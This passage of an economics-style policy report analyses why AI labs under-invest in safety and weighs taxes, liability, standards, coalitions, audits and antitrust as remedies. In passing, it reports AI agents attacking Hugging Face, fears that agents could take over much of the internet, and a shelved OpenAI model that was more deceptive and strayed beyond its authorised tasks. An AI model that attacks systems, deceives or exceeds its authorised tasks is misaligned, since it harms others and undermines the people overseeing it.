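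Common knowledge would help if the companies faced a coordination problem, but it would help little in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described their position as the latter. The companies' official replies do not settle which of the two they face. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed it might be necessary to pace development and hoped to contribute to government-led work "alongside other labs". Anthropic welcomed the agreement. Neither company offered to go first in the replies as Gold quotes them.

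Amodei set out a plan in September. He had come to believe that AI was speeding up its own development, and he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the models of the time. He argues that they can learn more from current models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

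Amodei's first step is for each company to give outside evaluators permanent access, which Anthropic has committed to do on its own. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Only the last two steps would directly slow anyone down, and both need other parties. Amodei writes that coordination would allow time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. A company that slowed down alone would sacrifice that advantage.

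Rival executives responded quickly. Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and Hassabis and Elon Musk also expressed support. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been working together on a safety framework for several weeks. OpenAI's head of policy would not give details.

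Governments were less enthusiastic. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought it would let China get ahead. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". Even if the American companies solved their coordination problem, the United States and China would still have one between them.

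### Safety or protection from competitors?

Some critics think the leading companies want to protect their position. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, argued that calls for stricter safety could preserve the leaders' advantage by letting them set the rules for everyone else. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar point about the law Amodei proposed on November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The law would require government testing, a resident evaluator and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company used a new model to build the next one.

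Fixed costs like these do weigh more heavily on small firms. A $100 million requirement would take about 0.1% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it listed its shares, but 10% of a start-up's money if it had $1 billion. Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic privately promoted a draft bill in October that would have overridden some state safety rules. After the draft leaked, Anthropic said it would revise that part, and Amodei's November essay opposes broad limits on state laws.

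A wait of 60 to 90 days is harder to explain as protection for the leaders. It would most disadvantage the company with the best model, which could otherwise use that model to pull further ahead. The proposal would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a distant follower could use the time to catch up and would be held back only as it drew close.

A leading company that wanted to avoid a disaster and one that wanted fewer rivals would both favour rules that bind everyone, and such rules could improve safety even if the motive was profit. But critics are right that the companies' support is poor evidence of how much the rules would help outsiders, because a pace that suited the leading companies would be closer to the industry optimum than to the efficient level.

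Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* suggests that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while under pressure to catch up with Airbus, leading to crashes that killed many people. The crashes also badly damaged Boeing, so the case shows that competition can make a firm careless even when it bears much of the harm.

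### Restraint without an agreement

Several developers delayed or weakened products in 2026 without waiting for their rivals to do the same. In the simplest race models, by contrast, a firm gives up safety whenever that improves its chance of winning by enough.

| Developer | What it held back | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, February to June** | General access to its Mythos model | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account |
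| **OpenAI, August** | Two weeks of one kind of training, and its largest planned training run of that kind | No figure |
| **OpenAI, September** | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
| **Moonshot, October** | Cyberattack material in the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81% |
| **Anthropic, November** | Start of training for its next major model | At least six weeks |

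Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes OpenAI's August pause in frontier RL training, which followed the Hugging Face attack and concerns about Astra's hacking ability. In September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, Reuters reported. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most powerful models that month even though it lost ground to competitors by doing so, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

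Anthropic's November delay is the most direct attempt at pacing. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of training to January to strengthen its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident forced the decision. Smaller experiments continued, which made up for some of the lost time. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable.

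These cases show that developers can act cautiously even while racing. They are consistent with the public-goods models, in which every firm invests in some safety for its own benefit. OpenAI had strong private reasons to act, because its AI models had attacked another company, and an AI model that ignores the limits of its task is a worse product. A case would count against the public-goods models only if the firm gave up more for safety than it got back.

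Some of the losses also look modest. OpenAI had a replacement for the shelved model within about two months. Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored far above its predecessor's 33% on the hacking test, and by early December Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked it first among models whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic released new products in September and November, so the later training run did not interrupt its current sales. The effect on future models could be larger. Tech Trenches quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The warning appeared in a document where false statements carry legal risk.

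Restraint may also bring commercial benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices and that rivals become interested in copying a practice once a few job candidates mention it. He calls this a "race to the top". If he is right, safety attracts staff to a company as it attracts customers to the travel agencies in Tsoy's model, and the company itself gains part of the public benefit. Amodei gives no figures. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi accepts that the effect exists but objects that Anthropic also draws others into a faster race for capability and that its standards are still far too low.

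Outsiders also can't easily check how much a company has held back. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company itself will decide when its safety work is good enough for it to resume. As in Fudenberg and Koh's models, even a real delay does little to make rivals slow down if they can't verify it.

### Why spending figures cannot settle the question

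Companies publish only fragments of what they spend on safety, so we can't add up their spending to look for under-investment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. The overhead figure covers a single safeguard and the Anthropic figures cover only staff changes, so neither company's total can be worked out from them.

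Developers' promises to invest in safety are not reliable. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control highly capable AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received anything close to that amount.

A budget would also omit much of what counts as safety investment in this report. Delaying a training run by six weeks may cost a company a great deal in lost sales, but accountants wouldn't record that loss as safety spending. They might record the full cost of monitoring as safety spending, even though monitoring also catches ordinary faults that customers would complain about.

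Even if we knew exactly what each of four firms spent on safety, we couldn't tell how far that fell short of the efficient amount. In the running model, a firm with a private share of 0.1 spends $0.5 million, and the efficient amount is $50 million. If the private share were 0.25 and a unit of safety prevented $4 million of damage instead of $10 million, each firm would still spend $0.5 million, but the efficient amount would be only $8 million. The firms' accounts would look identical in both cases, although the efficient amount is 100 times what they spend in the first and 16 times in the second.

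An increase in spending is just as hard to interpret. If the technology becomes more dangerous and each unit of safety prevents twice as much harm, a firm in the running model quadruples its spending from $0.5 million to $2 million. The efficient amount also quadruples, from $50 million to $200 million. The firm still provides a tenth of the efficient level of safety, and its shortfall in spending has grown from $49.5 million to $198 million.

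To measure a firm's under-investment in safety, we would need to know how much harm another dollar of safety work prevents and how much of that harm the firm would bear. Comparing developers with one another, as King and Lenox compared chemical firms, could show which are more careful than their peers, but all of them could still be investing far less than the efficient amount.

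## What would bring safety closer to the efficient level?

In the running model, each of the four firms chooses 1 unit of safety, while 4 units each would be best for the industry and 10 for everyone affected. The firms could get from 1 to 4 themselves if they could hold one another to an agreement. Getting from 4 to 10 usually takes a government, because outsiders bear 60% of the harm.

### Making firms pay for the harm

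The classic remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for the harm it passes on to others. Suppose each firm's technology causes a quarter of the $1,000 million of expected harm. The firm already bears 10% of any harm. If the government charges it for the other 90%, another unit of safety saves it $1 million in its own losses and $9 million in tax. It therefore provides 10 units, the efficient level, and pays $135 million in tax, which is 90% of the remaining $150 million of expected harm. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that taxes can help indirectly by raising public revenue, which a government could spend on safety research.

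A smaller tax is enough if it only needs to correct the harm firms do to one another. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms that automate jobs reduce demand for one another's products, because workers who lose their income buy less. If automating one more task costs *N* firms a total of ℓ in lost demand, the firm that automates already bears 1/*N* of that loss, so the corrective tax is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*). With four firms, the tax is 75% of the loss.

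Such a tax requires the government to know how much each firm automates, and a tax on harm requires it to trace the harm to a firm, which is difficult for errors on the web. In the running model, the government could instead charge every firm 90% of the total harm the industry causes. The incentive would be the same, because a unit of safety lowers the total by $10 million whichever firm provides it. But each firm would owe $540 million, and the four together would pay more than three times the total harm.

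Liability works like a tax that firms pay after the damage, so it is too weak when the damage exceeds what a firm owns. Suppose a firm worth $20 billion could cause a $100 billion disaster, and each unit of safety lowers the chance by one in 10,000. A unit is worth $10 million to society, as before. Without liability, the firm would lose 10% of the damage, or $10 billion, and provide 1 unit. Full liability raises its possible loss only to the $20 billion it has, so it provides 2 units instead of the efficient 10.

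The government could require the firm to insure against the full $100 billion. If the insurer inspected the firm and cut the premium by $10 million for each unit of safety, the firm would again choose 10 units. If the insurer could not tell a careful firm from a careless one, the insured firm would have less reason to be careful than it would without insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends a narrow mandate that covers catastrophes and encourages developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that they own together. A developer could not use an insurer of which it was the sole owner. The article's author works for an AI insurance company but says it did not fund the research.

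### When developers think the risk is small

The effect of liability also depends on what a firm expects to pay. If a firm thinks that safety work prevents half as much harm as the regulator thinks, full liability leads it to provide 5 units of safety instead of 10. A tax that the regulator sets in advance from its own estimate raises this to 9.5 units, because each unit saves the firm $9 million in tax and, by the firm's estimate, $0.5 million of its own losses.

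The regulator could correct the last half unit only if it knew what the developer believes. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles point out in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a developer would not report its beliefs truthfully, because the correct tax is lower for a pessimistic developer. They also find a larger problem when a developer can test a system on some users before deciding whether to release it to everyone.

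Suppose the chance of learning how harmful the system is equals the square root of the fraction of the population that tries it. A trial on 1% of people then has a 10% chance of revealing the harm, and a trial on 9% has a 30% chance. The best trial size depends on the value of knowing the harm for certain, divided by the expected net loss from releasing the system to everyone immediately. If the regulator puts this ratio at 0.2, the formula of Guerreiro and colleagues gives a trial on 1% of the population. An optimistic developer that puts it at 0.6 would choose 9%.

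A single tax rate cannot correct this, because developers with different beliefs would respond to it with trials of different sizes. A 1% limit on trial size would work, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and would otherwise run a trial at least that large. The regulator then approves or withdraws the system based on the result. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this policy reaches the efficient outcome even when the regulator doesn't know what developers believe and liability is limited. They consider the European Union's approach closer to this policy and the American one closer to liability.

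The proof defines efficiency by society's beliefs about the risk, which the regulator shares. If the developer were right and the regulator wrong, the same policy would enforce the regulator's mistake. The model also has only one developer, so no rival can gain a lead during the trial.

### Minimum standards that backfire

A regulator could also order every firm to provide 10 units. It would need to know the right number and check that firms complied, but it would not have to wait for an accident or put a price on one. In the running model, a standard set too low does no harm, because firms already provide 1 unit for their own benefit.

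*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a low standard can do harm when one firm builds on another's work. In the model, a developer produces a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist firm adapts it for a particular use, such as health care. In the simplest example, each unit of safety in the final product earns 1 in revenue, which the two firms split equally. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

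Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5. The developer earns half of 0.5 and pays 0.25², which leaves it with 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety of at least 0.4. The product already meets that standard, with a safety of 0.5. But if the developer does nothing, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.4 itself, and it still makes a small profit. The developer then gets half of 0.4, or 0.2, while spending nothing on safety. It therefore stops working on safety, and the product's safety falls to 0.4. Without the rule, the developer could not have shifted the work this way, because the specialist would have added only 0.25 to whatever it received.

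In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. Laufer and colleagues prove that, whenever costs are quadratic and both firms would otherwise invest in both safety and performance, some standard for the specialist backfires, but a standard for the developer alone never does. Standards for both firms can even raise their profits. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, each adds 0.5 and earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875, and the product becomes twice as safe. The standards work like an enforceable agreement, because each firm would otherwise ignore the revenue that its safety work brings the other.

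Tsoy finds that a weak safety standard does not backfire in his model of travel agencies and their chatbot provider. The agencies bring safety up to the same total however much the provider has done. A standard below that total never forces them to do more, so the provider cannot exploit it. Whether a weak rule backfires therefore depends on whether downstream firms would make up for a less safe model even without the rule.

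### Agreements that members can leave

Firms could also agree among themselves to be safer. Suppose some of the four firms in the running model agree to choose the safety level that maximises their joint profit. If *m* firms join, each provides *m* units of safety, and each firm outside the agreement still provides 1. Gains are in millions of dollars a year.

| Members | Units per member | Total safety | Gain per member | Gain per non-member |
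|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 4 | – | 3.5 |
| **2** | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5.5 |
| **3** | 3 | 10 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| **4** | 4 | 16 | 8 | – |

If all four firms join and one leaves, the other three each cut their safety from 4 units to 3, because they now consider only three firms' losses. The firm that leaves gets 9.5 instead of 8, so an agreement of four is unstable. A firm that leaves a group of three gets 5.5 either way, so an agreement of three can be stable. In general, a member of a group of *m* firms gains (*m* − 1)(3 − *m*)/2 by staying rather than leaving, which is negative for any group larger than three.

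This formula does not depend on the number of firms in the industry. In an industry of ten firms, three members and seven non-members would provide 16 units in total, compared with 100 at the industry optimum. The limit of three does depend on costs. It is two on the steeper cost curve used earlier (*k* = 3), still three on the flatter one (*k* = 1.5), and five on a nearly flat one (*k* = 1.1).

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses a model of this kind for treaties that no third party can enforce. Real treaties are much larger. The average environmental agreement has 25 member countries (Harstad, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*). But the number of members doesn't measure how much each one gives up. In the first period of the Kyoto Protocol, 35 countries committed to cutting emissions by an average of only 5% from 1990 levels.

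The repeated game gave a more hopeful result than the coalition model, since all four firms could sustain 4 units each if their discount factor was at least 1/2. The results differ because a firm that leaves the coalition is rewarded by the others' continued cooperation, whereas in the repeated game they all go back to 1 unit, which leaves that firm with a payoff of 3.5 per round.

That threat is hard to believe if the remaining firms can talk, because they would each earn 5.5 by continuing as a group of three and only 3.5 by giving up. A large agreement therefore needs a renegotiation-proof punishment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence about how well these measures work in the long run.

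### Pledges that depend on others

An assurance contract changes what a firm gets by refusing to join, because it binds those who sign only if enough others sign. Suppose the four firms can sign a contract to provide 4 units each, which is void unless all four sign. A firm that refuses gets 3.5, because there is no agreement for it to benefit from. A firm that signs gets 8 if the others sign too and 3.5 if they don't, so signing never leaves it worse off than refusing.

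If three signatures were enough to bind the firms that signed, each firm would want to be the one left out. The same problem can arise even when the contract requires all four signatures, because after one firm refuses, the other three could sign a new contract for 3 units each, and the firm that refused would get 9.5. A firm will therefore sign the four-firm contract only if it believes that the other three wouldn't sign a new one without it.

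The contract also has to be enforceable, because a firm that signed and then secretly provided 1 unit would get 12.5. Enforcement matters less when firms face a coordination problem, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do when the hazard is high enough. The contract then only has to get all the firms to start together and let them see that the others have started. Hassabis's informal remark that he would support a pause if every competitor joined has the structure of an assurance contract.

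### Audits without a speed limit

The most prominent agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and appoint a board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no legal force, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or testing method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

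Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so it does not remove their incentive to race. Suppose that, in his model, audits led all three laboratories to raise the share of computing power they use for safety research from 5% to 25%. They would also raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If a common rule also held them to the speed that is jointly best for all three, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4%.

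The model probably overstates how much labs would speed up, because its labs earn nothing from serving customers and so can divert as much computing power from them as they want. Real companies need that revenue. But the comparison still shows why an agreement that covers only safety work can achieve much less than one that also covers speed.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the jointly best speed if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so the contest would end. Each lab's discoveries would also make every other lab's systems more capable and more dangerous, so each lab would bear all of the hazard that its own research added. Gan cautions that real releases come late and leave out a lot, and that foreign rivals can use them too.

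### What disclosure would have to reveal

A limit on speed requires somebody to know how capable each company's unreleased models are. Current laws give governments some of this information. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing a threshold of training computation. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess the models' risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report critical incidents and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

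These reports help with one of the problems in the repeated games, because an incident report identifies a company and lets its rivals or a regulator respond to that company instead of abandoning the whole agreement. But incidents are rare, and a published policy shows only what a company intends to do. The information about internal models goes mainly to governments, so rivals that threatened to speed up again would still not know when to do it. A government would have to tell them or punish the company itself.

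Outside evaluators with employee-like access could report on a company's capabilities before release. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes giving evaluators this access as the first step of Amodei's plan. The evaluators could give rivals an estimate of the company's progress without revealing its methods, which is roughly what the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need. When the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile, a few months of hidden progress can break an agreement, so evaluators would have to report often and on every leading developer. Without an agreement, knowing rivals' progress could make a close race more dangerous, as it does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

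### Mergers and antitrust law

Mergers can close the gap between firms without any agreement or inspection. If the four firms in the running model merged into two and kept all their safety teams, each new firm would bear 20% of the harm and each team would provide 2 units instead of 1. If all four merged into one, each team would provide 4 units, which is the industry optimum and the most that mergers can achieve.

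The extra safety from a full merger is worth $90 million, because it raises the gain to everyone from $38 million to $128 million. But a monopolist can also raise prices and has less reason to improve its products. If these effects cost society more than $90 million, the merger would do more harm than good. A merger would also end the competition for customers that makes Tsoy's travel agencies more careful.

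Antitrust law restricts agreements between separate firms. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow AI development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, which may violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection. According to Gan, Justice Department guidance under that act calls for weighing the benefits and harms of qualifying joint ventures and standards.

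Official guidance is also incomplete. In December 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 it asked for comments on new ones, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The old guidelines protected most collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of a market, and the leading AI developers would together have far more. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

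Several current and former officials doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Companies can also ask the department to review a specific plan in advance.

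The officials' position is more convincing for sharing technical information than for coordinating development. A 2014 policy statement says that companies can generally share technical information about cyber threats, and sharing a method for detecting deception in AI models looks similar. Mondaq notes that this precedent does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The question was still open on November 17, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel whether an agreement to do so needs special protection.

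The legal risk is therefore greatest for the agreements that would do most to slow a race. These agreements attract suspicion because firms that agree to release products later may also be agreeing to compete less. Companies obeying a legal speed limit would not need such an agreement, and a government could take outsiders' losses into account when setting the limit.
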